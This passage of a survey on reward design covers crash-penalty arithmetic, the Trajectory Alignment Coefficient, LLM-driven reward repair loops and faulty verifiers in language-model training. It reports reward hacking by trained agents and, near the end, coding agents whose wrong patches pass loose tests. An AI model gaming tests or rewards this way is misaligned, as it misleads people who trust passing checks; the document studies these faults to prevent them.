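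Knox and colleagues convert the indifference point into distance. At q = 1/6, there are five successful trips for every crash, and the crash happens halfway through a trip, so the car covers 5.5 trip lengths per collision. If each trip is 10 kilometres, that is one collision every 55 kilometres. Even the strictest of the nine driving rewards set an acceptable crash rate about 2,000 times that of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, but the gap is so large that neither point matters much.

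To lower the acceptable risk to one in a million, the return for a crash in the example would have to be about −10 million. One objection is that an agent with such a penalty would crash a few times early in training and then learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The smaller penalty is then temporary shaping, and the reward that defines the task stays the same.

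The program that trains the agent can also undo a careful choice of penalty. Some programs clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Knox warns about this in slides, using the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving. If the program clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the reward for a collision becomes −1, and the agent will accept any risk of a crash below one in two.

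### Measuring agreement over many comparisons

A single wrong preference proves that a reward has a fault, but it does not show how well the reward matches the person's judgement overall. For this, Muslimani and colleagues propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, or gambles over trajectories, and the designer ranks the same items by expected return. The coefficient measures how far the two rankings agree, using a statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

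σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

Here P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ the pairs that only the person ties. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. The formula ignores any pairs the person leaves unranked.

The driving example has four items: a successful drive, staying parked, a crash, and a risky drive that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and otherwise crashes. A sensible person would rank them as success, parked, risky drive, crash. With the returns above, the risky drive is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked under the reward. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

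Suppose the designer now makes the crash worse:

| Return for a crash | Expected return of the risky drive | Pairs that agree | Pairs that disagree | Pairs only the reward ties | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last reward has a perfect score, but its indifference point is still one crash in 11 trips. The coefficient does not reflect this problem because the list contains no drive with a smaller risk. If the person also ranks a drive with a 5 per cent chance of a crash, and places it below staying parked, the score drops to 0.8.

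The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight. If a successful drive had a return of −1 instead of 10, and a crash still had −50, the reward would get only one pair wrong, by ranking staying parked above arriving safely. It would score 0.67, the same as the original reward, even though the original produces a reckless driver and this one produces a car that never leaves its parking space.

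### Changes to the reward that leave the score alone

Two rewards that define the same task should get the same coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping never changes the coefficient if the two items in each compared pair have the same distribution of starting states. Their proof covers infinite trajectories.

Shaping lowers each trajectory's return by the potential of its starting state, so it can reverse a preference between trajectories that start in different states. Suppose one trajectory has a return of 5 and another, from a different starting state, has a return of 4. If the potentials of their starting states are 2 and 0, the shaped returns are 3 and 4, which reverses the preference. Some potential function can do this to any pair with different starting distributions, so having the same starting distribution is necessary as well as sufficient for the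 preference to survive all such shaping.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each also leaves the coefficient unchanged if trajectories never end. If episodes differ in length, the constant can change the ranking, as it did for the robot in the maze.

### Does the score help people choose a reward?

Muslimani and colleagues tested this with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. In the task, an agent moved around a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It had to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from an expert, and repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions.

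Each participant worked under three conditions. In one, they saw only the reward functions. In another, they also saw the coefficient for each reward, and in the third they saw the coefficient and a plot comparing the rankings.

| | Reward only | With coefficient | With coefficient and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the reward that trained better policies | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Reported workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
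| Average time in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

The 41 per cent improvement in choices reported in the paper is relative; the share of good choices rose by roughly 30 percentage points. Nine of the 11 participants found the information most useful in one of the conditions that included the coefficient. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and they exclude the time spent producing a ranking.

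The test favoured the coefficient in two ways. The "expert" ranking was based on time without hunger, the same measure that later decided which policies were better, so a participant could do well just by picking the reward with the higher score. The two rewards in a pair also usually differed greatly in quality. In 11 of the 12 pairs, one reward trained agents that averaged about 30 to 52 steps without hunger out of 200, and the other trained agents that averaged fewer than two. The study shows that people use an accurate score well, but it does not show that the score can separate two plausible rewards when a real expert supplies the ranking.

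### From choosing a reward to tuning and learning one

In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder problem. The practitioners had to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs and, after every change to the weights, the new returns for both clips in each pair. Six participants also saw the coefficient.

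Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the participant had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent if not. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported a 30 per cent lower workload. The difference in landings is only just statistically significant, and the groups were tiny. The average and standard error for the group without the coefficient imply that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never worked. The coefficient's benefit is still notable because the other group could have worked it out from the returns on the screen.

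Tuning remained slow, with an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without. The researchers therefore developed a method that learns the weights directly. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for this because it moves in jumps, when a pair changes order, and gives a learning program no direction in between. Their substitute, Soft-TAC, is the average over all pairs of

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

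where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. As α grows, the average approaches the coefficient. The paper proves that in this limit, if the labels contain no errors and some available reward agrees with all of them, the rewards with the best score are exactly those that agree with every label. It also proves that the best reward stays the same under a common kind of labelling error, as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong.

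When a reward ranks a pair in the wrong order by a wide margin, tanh is almost flat, so the pair has little effect on training. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function for learning from preferences, the pair still has a strong effect. Reducing the pair's influence helps if the person labelled it incorrectly, but it also weakens a correct label on a rare and serious failure.

In Lunar Lander, agents trained on rewards learned with Soft-TAC landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for cross-entropy, a difference that chance could explain. Agents trained on the simulator's standard reward did so 100 per cent of the time. Soft-TAC had a clearer advantage in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the preferred trajectory was the one with the faster lap. It gave progress along the track a weight of 7.0, and the resulting laps averaged 271 seconds, while cross-entropy gave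 progress a weight of 0.5 and the laps averaged 278 seconds. In both games, people had already chosen the features and the method only set their weights, so it cannot add a feature that the designer forgot.

### Behaviour that nobody compared

A reward can get a perfect score even when its best policy is useless. Take the robot in the corridor, which received a bonus of 1 for every step towards the exit. Suppose a person ranks four trajectories from best to worst: walk straight out, wait one step and then walk out, take one step and stop, never move. Their returns are 2.8, 2.5, 1 and 0, so the coefficient is 1. But pacing back and forth forever has a higher return, about 5.3. If the person adds it to the list and ranks it last, the coefficient drops to 0.2.

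The choice of trajectories therefore matters as much as the number. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including varied behaviour, and they took their 12 trajectories for the grid task from agents at different stages of training. Scores from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200. With 25 trajectories, the average correlation was 0.93, so a small sample can stand in for a larger one of the same kind. But a loophole missing from all 1,200 would go unnoticed.

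Such gaps are likely when the trajectories come from an agent trained on a good reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who used the coefficient to score rewards written by Gemini 3, took their 500 test trajectories from an agent learning from the true reward. Behaviour that only a faulty reward would encourage might never appear among them. The scores also depended heavily on the objective. With an extremely detailed description of a traffic-control task, the model's reward scored 1.00 when the true aim was a high average speed, but 0.17 when the aim was to balance speed against safe distances. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also uses trajectories from training to compare learned rewards with the true one.

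A high score is also not evidence that the simulator is accurate. If a simulated floor grips better than the real one, a person may sensibly prefer a video of a robot running to one of it walking. The reward can rank the videos the same way, but the real robot will still slip. A faulty termination condition can similarly hide its own effects. If every episode ends when a humanoid robot stumbles, no trajectory shows it recovering, so people can't express a preference for recovery.

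People also disagree with one another. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, asked ten people familiar with the game which of two driving agents better fitted a description that mentioned winning, obeying the rules and good sportsmanship. They agreed 78.5 per cent of the time. If there are no ties, that corresponds to a coefficient of 0.57, so a reward that matches one person perfectly may score much lower against another.

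The same study tried the coefficient as a filter. In each round, a language model wrote ten rewards, and the system trained agents only on the five with the highest scores. The scores were based on a video-interpreting model's preferences among earlier agents. Ma and colleagues found that the scores predicted which trained agents the video model would prefer comfortably better than chance only when they used about 100 preferences. The system had collected ten per round for at most four rounds, so the filter probably contributed little. For comparison, a complete ranking of 12 trajectories provides 66 pairs.

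### What non-experts can write and predict

All these checks rely on people judging behaviour instead of writing rewards. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested how well people without AI expertise can do each. They used three simple tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to collect a passenger and keep its battery charged.

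Fifteen participants watched a video of the desired behaviour and specified it in two ways. For a goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they filled in a table with a score for each combination of fact and action. An answer was correct if it led an ideal agent to behave as in the video.

The researchers expected goals to be easier, but only 18 per cent of the goals were correct, compared with 47 per cent of the rewards. People often listed facts that were true only partway through the task. For example, they included "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end, so the goal was impossible to achieve. A reward can include a score for such a step and still produce the right behaviour.

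In a follow-up with five people, the videos highlighted when a fact stopped being true. Correct answers rose to 73 per cent for goals and 67 per cent for rewards. In another version, participants scored facts without actions, and 67 per cent of answers were correct with either method. The large advantage for rewards in the main study therefore seems to have come from how it presented the task. Participants still preferred goals, and in the main study they took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 to write a reward.

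Another 15 people saw a finished goal or reward and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93 per cent of the time for goals and 91 per cent for rewards. Recognising the behaviour a reward produces was much easier than writing the reward, but guessing alone would have been right 33 per cent of the time, and the tasks were small and involved no randomness.

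Counting an answer as correct if it produces one particular trajectory is a looser standard than faithfulness. About 9 per cent of the reward answers made the desired behaviour optimal but made some other behaviour equally optimal. Other answers may have ranked imperfect behaviour in ways the participant would have rejected, but the study didn't measure this.

### Training a checker on code that runs

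A program trained to recognise wrong encodings could do some of this checking. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SemOPT*, built such a checker for optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest production plan. A language model turns a written description of the problem into code, and a solver finds the best answer. *SemOPT* defines a semantic error as code that runs and returns an answer but misstates the problem.

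On one set of industrial problems, semantic errors were more common than code that failed to run or had no feasible solution, and they were harder to fix. When the language model reviewed its own work three times, it corrected 66.7 per cent of the failures that the solver exposed but only 21.4 per cent of the semantic errors.

To train the checker, Zhou and colleagues had a language model write several programs for each of a set of problems with known optimal values. They discarded programs that did not run and labelled the rest as right or wrong by comparing their answers with the known value. They also planted errors in correct programs to produce convincing wrong ones. They then trained a small language model to score the right program in each pair higher than the wrong one.

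On three test sets, the checker scored a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen wrong one 74 to 83 per cent of the time. The same model without this training did so 55 to 62 per cent of the time. General language models have done similarly badly on related tasks. One was right only 55 per cent of the time when checking planning code for errors.

SemOPT uses the checker's score to decide whether a first attempt is good enough. If not, it searches for a better one, and can revise the modelling strategy as well as the equations or code. The paper reports an average gain of 7.6 percentage points over the best earlier method on three complex test sets. That figure counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts is right, and a user would need to know the answer to pick the right attempt. When the checker chooses the attempt, the average gain is 3.7 points. Replacing the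 checker with a general language model, while keeping the same search, lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

The labels can be wrong because an incorrect program can still produce the right value. If a program omits a storage limit that the best plan never reaches, its answer is correct and it is labelled faithful in the training data. The researchers therefore also checked 100 problems against reference formulations, partly by hand, and SemOPT still did better than the strongest specially trained model.

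SemOPT's tests do not include reinforcement learning, but planting errors should carry over to MDPs fairly easily. A program could take a sound encoding and swap two frames of reference, raise the height at which an episode ends, or remove the goal position from the reward. The checker would be trained only on the kinds of error that someone had thought to plant.

Labelling encodings by their optimal value carries over less well to reinforcement learning. In a production problem, the optimal value is a cost in the problem's own units. In an MDP, multiplying every reward by ten changes the optimal return but not the task, and two rewards for different tasks can have the same optimal return. For most robot tasks, the optimal return is also unknown. An encoding could instead be labelled correct if its reward ranks trajectories as a person did, but someone would have to collect such rankings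 for many tasks.

This kind of checker also learns from problems with one accepted answer, so it could not identify which meaning of "overall network performance" a network's owner intended.

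## Finding and repairing errors through trial training

A short training run can expose errors that a ranking of trajectories misses, because an agent trained on a faulty reward tends to find the behaviour that earns the most reward.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, built a repair loop around such runs. Whereas ARPG corrects each stage of an MDP before training, this loop changes only the reward and leaves the rest of the encoding alone:

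1. A language model reads a description of the task and writes a reward function, which adds bonuses to the task's own reward for success.
2. An agent trains with this reward for 500 episodes.
3. A program compares the agent's average reward per episode with its success rate, the share of episodes in which it completed the task.
4. If the success rate is at least 95 per cent, the loop stops. Otherwise, the program names a likely fault if the results fit one, and the language model revises the reward using the results, any diagnosis and a fixed list of common faults.

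The model can revise the reward up to three times. A new agent then trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes with the final version. A third revision goes into this full training without a trial first.

The program uses fixed thresholds to diagnose faults. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 0.2, it reports reward hacking, because the agent seems to be collecting bonuses instead of doing the task. If both numbers are below 0.1, the bonuses are probably too small to guide learning. Another rule checks for stalled learning, but it requires more than 1,000 episodes, so it never applies to a 500-episode trial.

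### A reward for walking in circles

The tasks come mainly from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. One generated reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5 per cent of episodes.

In MiniGrid, reaching the goal earns at most 1 and ends the episode. Under the shaped reward, 50 forward steps earn at least as much, so the best policy is to put off reaching the goal. The agent learned what the reward encoded, so the fault lay in the shaping. Wang and colleagues call this problem reward flooding.

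They also found rewards that misused the simulator's interface and, more rarely, bonuses that were too small. In MiniGrid, for example, action 0 turns the agent left, but a language model may mistake the action numbers for compass directions. Other rewards read data fields that the simulator does not document. A description of the interface that listed every action code, observation code and data field removed the interface errors, and every reward function that Wang and colleagues evaluated with it passed an automatic check for them.

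A different DoorKey reward shows a full repair:

| Version | Main features | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 for the key, 0.25 for the door, 0.01 per step for holding the key | 29% |
| Second | No bonus for holding the key; a bonus for getting further across the grid | 67% |
| Third | 0.5 for each milestone; more bonuses for exploring | 78% |
| Final | No continuing bonuses; a penalty after 60 steps without movement | 99% |

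The first three success rates come from 500-episode trials and the last from the full 3,000 episodes, so longer training may explain part of the final rise. The success rate was above 20 per cent from the start, so by the published thresholds the program should never have reported a fault. The language model apparently found the problem from its own code, the results and the list of common faults, which includes bonuses for every step.

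### How much the diagnosis adds

The table gives average success rates over ten runs with the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to fetch a key from a side room and unlock another door to reach its target.

| Task | No added reward | Model's first attempt | With the loop | Hand-written bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
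| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The loop did better than the first attempt in all five tasks, but in the last two the agent did best with no added reward. Extra training does not explain the large gains. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on first-attempt rewards for as many episodes as the loop used in total, success reached only 57.9 per cent on DoorKey and 54.8 per cent on KeyCorridor.

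They then varied what the language model received when it revised a reward:

| Information for the revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and the list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, the list and the diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The fixed list recovered much of the gain, and the rest could be due to chance. On DoorKey, one of the ten runs without a diagnosis reached only 1 per cent, while the other nine averaged about 97 per cent. A diagnosis might have improved that run, but one run is too little evidence to tell.

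The comparison with first attempts was also uneven, because those rewards came from a shorter prompt without the list. In a fairer test, the first attempt and the loop had the same full prompt and initial reward. Across three language models and two tasks, revision changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The full prompt alone was sometimes enough, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose first DoorKey rewards led to 99.5 per cent success.

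However, this test had little power to detect a benefit. The largest gain was on KeyCorridor with Claude Opus 5, from 84.2 to 99.9 per cent, where four of the ten runs improved and six stayed the same. With only four changed runs, the statistical test used cannot give a p-value below 0.125, even before correction. Revision may well fix the occasional bad reward, but showing this would take more runs.

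A simpler search did about as well as the loop with the same number of model calls and training episodes. It wrote two rewards, tried both, revised the better one in two ways without any diagnosis, and kept the best. With Haiku, it reached 98.4 per cent on DoorKey and 61.7 per cent on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6 and 46.5 per cent for the loop, although chance could explain both differences.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a related experiment with Eureka, a reward search that trains a policy on each of many candidate rewards. Whether Eureka wrote all 16 candidates at once or over several rounds of feedback made little difference on most of the ten robot-arm tasks, but writing them all at once did worst on three of the harder ones.

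### False alarms

High reward with low success can also mean that the agent is making real progress. Suppose the agent receives 0.5 for picking up the key and 0.3 for opening the door, and has learned to do both but not yet to reach the goal. Its average reward is 0.8 and its success rate is zero, so the program reports reward hacking, and the language model may remove bonuses that were working.

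Wang and colleagues suspect that this kind of error occurred on KeyCorridor, where success rose from 71 to 100 per cent when they removed the rule. But each figure is an average of only three runs. Removing the rule for stalled learning appeared to cut success from 71 to 18 per cent, even though that rule never applied. The unchanged loop averaged from 35 to 87 per cent in different sets of runs, so the apparent benefit of removing a rule could easily be noise.

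The evidence is much clearer for simulated running and hopping. The reward in these tasks is dense, meaning it is given for speed at every step, and no event counts as success, so the recorded success rate was always zero even when the average reward was around 2,000. The program reported reward hacking in every round, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the loop ended with an average return of 525, compared with 882 for an agent trained for the same total number of episodes on the simulator's standard reward.

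For these tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether the return is falling or has stopped rising. This ended the false alarms, but the loop still did no better than a first attempt.

### The measure of success is also an encoding

Comparing reward with success helps only if the measure of success is right. For DoorKey, the simulator records whether the agent reached the goal. Many tasks have no such record. Ma and colleagues point out in their Gran Turismo study that success can be too vague or too complex to define as a number.

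A success measure is usually easier to write than a reward because it only has to grade behaviour, not guide learning. But it can still fail to match the request. If the wireless network's owner wants fair service and someone measures success by total data rate, trial training will favour rewards that lead to poor service for distant users.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that was told to stand behind a package, maintain contact and push it to a target. The humanoid instead kicked or threw the package to the target when trained with rewards that Eureka had tuned using a numerical score.

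Standard benchmarks have similar gaps. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of 67 policies for humanoid walking and crawling. Nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's target score, and they judged all nine unnatural. The team also wrote two policies by hand that earned comparable scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The rating study was small, but these policies clearly miss the point of the request.

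Lee and colleagues instead judge the behaviour directly. They use a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, to divide the instruction into subtasks and score each one from video. They also use the model's description of what went wrong to revise the reward. The resulting behaviour followed instructions more closely than Eureka's, although a vision-language model also produced the final scores.

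Such a judge has its own limits. *Bird's-Eye View* compared a model's ratings with benchmark scores and found that the gap between them nearly doubled for the highest-scoring policies. Force and speed are also hard to see. Human ratings correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 on robot-arm tasks, but only at 0.36 on tasks that involved physical care of a person. People who rank videos to calculate a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient have the same difficulty.

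The team also measured whether repeated revision brought rewards closer to the benchmark's own reward. They tested four methods on ten robot-arm tasks and compared the first round with the fifth. The distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations and rose in ten. The benchmark's reward includes shaping, so distance from it doesn't directly measure distance from the task. Still, the result suggests that these searches mostly find rewards that are easier to learn from, without recovering what the designer meant.

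### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

People followed this loop by hand long before language models could. Eight groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had adjusted the rewards until the trained car drove well enough. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how this habit affects the reward. They call a reward overfit if it beats some alternative in the setting where the designer tuned it, but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

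Their experiments used Hungry-Thirsty, the grid with food and water on which Muslimani and colleagues later tested their coefficient. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The true measure of performance is again the number of steps without hunger. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

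Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the true measure. When they changed the discount factor and ranked the rewards again, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12. When they changed the learning rate, which controls how much the agent adjusts after each experience, the correlation was 0.11. For 107 expert-written rewards, the correlations between the rankings from pairs of learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

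These figures reflect more than overfitting. Random variation between runs also lowers the correlations, and changing the discount factor alters the MDP itself as well as how the agent learns.

In the most extreme case, one reward produced about 46 steps without hunger per episode with the DDQN algorithm and almost none with A2C. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 30 runs each, the averages were about 28 and 3. The gap was still wide, though smaller, as one would expect when the largest difference is chosen for repetition.

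They also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Just over half submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. One of them chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, for 0.3 per step, even though each number looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away. Even if the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way, it earns 2.7 walking there and about 10 while it eats, then loses 9 walking back thirsty. That is about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Most participants (83 per cent) judged how good each situation was in itself and neglected how rewards add up. Booth and colleagues identify this habit as the main cause of the wrong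 rewards.

By the study's measure, 15 of 22 participants had also overfitted. Each had tried and abandoned a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This share is a rough estimate, because the abandoned reward had to win by only four steps without hunger per episode, and the test ignored the algorithm the participant had chosen.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. The designer can then retune the learning reward without changing the task specification. They acknowledge that their method assumes a true measure of performance, which is often hard to write. Wang and colleagues trained every agent with the same algorithm, PPO, so their results don't show whether a repaired reward would work with a different algorithm.

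Methods for designing rewards may have the same weakness as the rewards themselves. *Bird's-Eye View* tested 30 features of such methods, many from earlier papers, on nine robot tasks. Only four clearly helped, including giving the language model a summary of the feedback.

### Failures that the trials did not contain

A reward can also depend too closely on the environment used for the trials. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used 1,560 training runs on two MiniGrid tasks to search for a helpful bonus. The bonus works like the relief of a need, and the agent has four needs that it can satisfy by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box.

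The reward that Metoyer selected helped on both tasks. It also partly helped on a version of KeyCorridor that was not part of the search, where it led to a solution in 4 of 20 runs, compared with none for agents without a bonus. A hand-designed reward succeeded in all 20 runs. It gave a bonus for exploring, picking up the key and opening the locked door, but not for handling other objects or doors.

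Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey with one change, an added action that reset all four needs to zero. Taking this action at the start of an episode immediately gave a reward of about 0.64. The success rate averaged over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 for agents without any bonus.

The bonuses could total at most 0.64 in an episode, so an agent could press the button once, collect them all and still go on to the goal. The best policy still included reaching the goal, but the agents failed to learn it. By the end of training, they pressed the button on 8 per cent of steps, less often than if they had acted at random.

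The button did not exist during the search, so this reward could not have been rejected for its response to it. Metoyer recommends adding such shortcuts to the trial environments in advance, which requires the designer to think of them.

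## Written instructions and automatic tests in language model training

A language model can also be the agent that learns. It receives a task in words, such as a maths question or a coding instruction, and an automatic verifier determines whether its output earns reward. The verifier might compare the answer with a key, run tests on the model's code, or be another language model that grades the response. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of it and reports that it underpins most open reasoning models. Because the instruction describes the task but the verifier supplies the reward, the reward can fail to match the task, as happens with robots.

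### The decision process behind a prompt

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its task fits the form of an MDP in two common ways:

| Part of the MDP | Answering a question | Repairing software |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far | The same, plus the project's current files |
| Action | The next token | A tool call, such as editing a file or running a command |
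| Transition | The text grows by one token | The files may change, and the tool's output joins the text |
| Reward | 1 if the verifier accepts the answer | 1 if the project passes the tests |
| Termination | The model finishes its answer | The model submits its work or reaches a limit |

The text so far, called the context, records everything the model has done, so even a reward that depends on earlier steps can be Markov here.

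Faults can also arise outside the tests. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent that could take up to 100 turns per task. The software that runs such agents often responds to a malformed command with a hint and lets the agent continue. If the agent then succeeds, the reward reinforces the malformed command too. In one public training setup that allowed this, training collapsed within 11 passes through the tasks. Giving no reward to attempts with invalid commands delayed the collapse until about the 42nd pass. Also checking the model's raw text, before lenient software could correct it, prevented the collapse.

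A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several responses to the same instruction. Each response gets a reward r of 1 or 0, and its advantage within the group is

A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every response in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

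### A wrong program that passes and a right one that fails

Suppose the instruction is "Write a function that removes duplicates from a list", and there are two tests. The function must turn [1, 1, 2] into [1, 2] and [5, 5, 3] into [5, 3]. The model writes four programs:

| Program | Result for [5, 5, 3] | Result for [1, 2, 1] | Removes duplicates | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first copy of each number | [5, 3] | [1, 2] | yes | 1 | +1 |
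| Drops a number if it equals the one just before it | [5, 3] | [1, 2, 1] | no | 1 | +1 |
| Keeps one copy of each number, smallest first | [3, 5] | [1, 2] | yes | 0 | −1 |
| Returns the list unchanged | [5, 5, 3] | [1, 2, 1] | no | 0 | −1 |

Training gives the program that only compares neighbours the same reinforcement as the correct program above it, and discourages the sorting program as much as the program that does nothing.

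A third test, with [1, 2, 1], would catch the neighbour program. *SWE-ABS* (2026) uses the term "semantic blind spot" for this kind of fault, where tests run the relevant code without checking enough of what it should do. The sorting program is a harder case because the instruction doesn't mention order. If the user wants the numbers to stay in their original order, the tests are right to reject the program and the instruction is incomplete. Otherwise, the instruction is fine and the tests are too strict.

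### Instruction clarity and instruction-test alignment

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, distinguishes instruction clarity (whether the instruction expresses the intended task well enough) from instruction-test alignment (whether the tests check what the instruction specifies).

The Qwen Team builds training tasks from changes that programmers made to real projects on GitHub. Its system removes a fix from a project but keeps the tests that came with the fix. The agent gets a description of the problem and has to write a new fix. Before accepting a task, the system checks that the tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code. But tests that meet this condition can still accept wrong fixes or reject correct ones, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWEPatchTest*.

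The Qwen Team gives four real examples of faulty tasks:

| Instruction | What the tests check | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "do-while loop" and nothing else | Such loops, plus operators the instruction doesn't mention | Unclear instruction |
| See the comments in a private chat channel | How the program handles one type of integer | Unclear instruction |
| Make a package load without an optional library | Unrelated physics calculations | Misaligned tests |
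| Write code to delete a dataset | The exact wording of a message, including a typing error | Misaligned tests |

To find such tasks, the team uses a language model agent as a judge. The judge works in a copy of the project, where it can open files, run commands and read the tests. It grades the instruction from 0 (well defined) to 3 (difficult to understand) and labels the tests as stricter than the instruction, more lenient or consistent with it. The team runs the judge several times and combines the results by vote.

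The version that was best at checking alignment is also given worked examples and the original fix, and takes 27 turns on average. On tasks that people had labelled, it identified 83 per cent of the clear tasks and rated no unclear task as clear. Alignment was harder to judge. It identified 87 per cent of the aligned tasks, but about a quarter of those it rated as aligned were not. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 77 clear tasks and 47 aligned ones, so mismatched tests were probably more common than unclear instructions.

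When the team trained a model on tasks that passed this filter, its scores improved on two of three benchmarks and stayed about the same on the third. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean a task is difficult.

Liu and colleagues counted the faults in a larger collection. They started with 17,861 tasks whose tests failed before the fix and passed after it. An agent examined each task and wrote plausible but wrong patches to see whether they would pass the tests.

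| Result | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tests don't match the instruction | 9,379 | 52.5% |
| – of these, the tests accept a wrong patch | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| The original fix doesn't solve the stated problem | 926 | 5.2% |
| Kept after the agent rewrote an incomplete instruction | 1,233 | 6.9% |
| Kept unchanged | 6,267 | 35.1% |
| Other | 56 | 0.3% |

The agent checked an instruction for completeness only when the fix and the tests were sound, so the table undercounts incomplete instructions. A language model also decided which patches were wrong, and it may have misjudged some. Still, training on the filtered tasks improved results on unseen tasks. Strengthening the loose tests also improved those results, even though it lowered the agent's scores on its training tasks.

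Neither tests nor human reviewers can always determine whether a patch is right. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Running all the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. Automatically generated tests found 260 that seemed to behave differently from the original fix, including 215 that the developers' tests had missed. Reviewers examined 77 of these suspicious patches, judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

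### What tests of the finished code leave out

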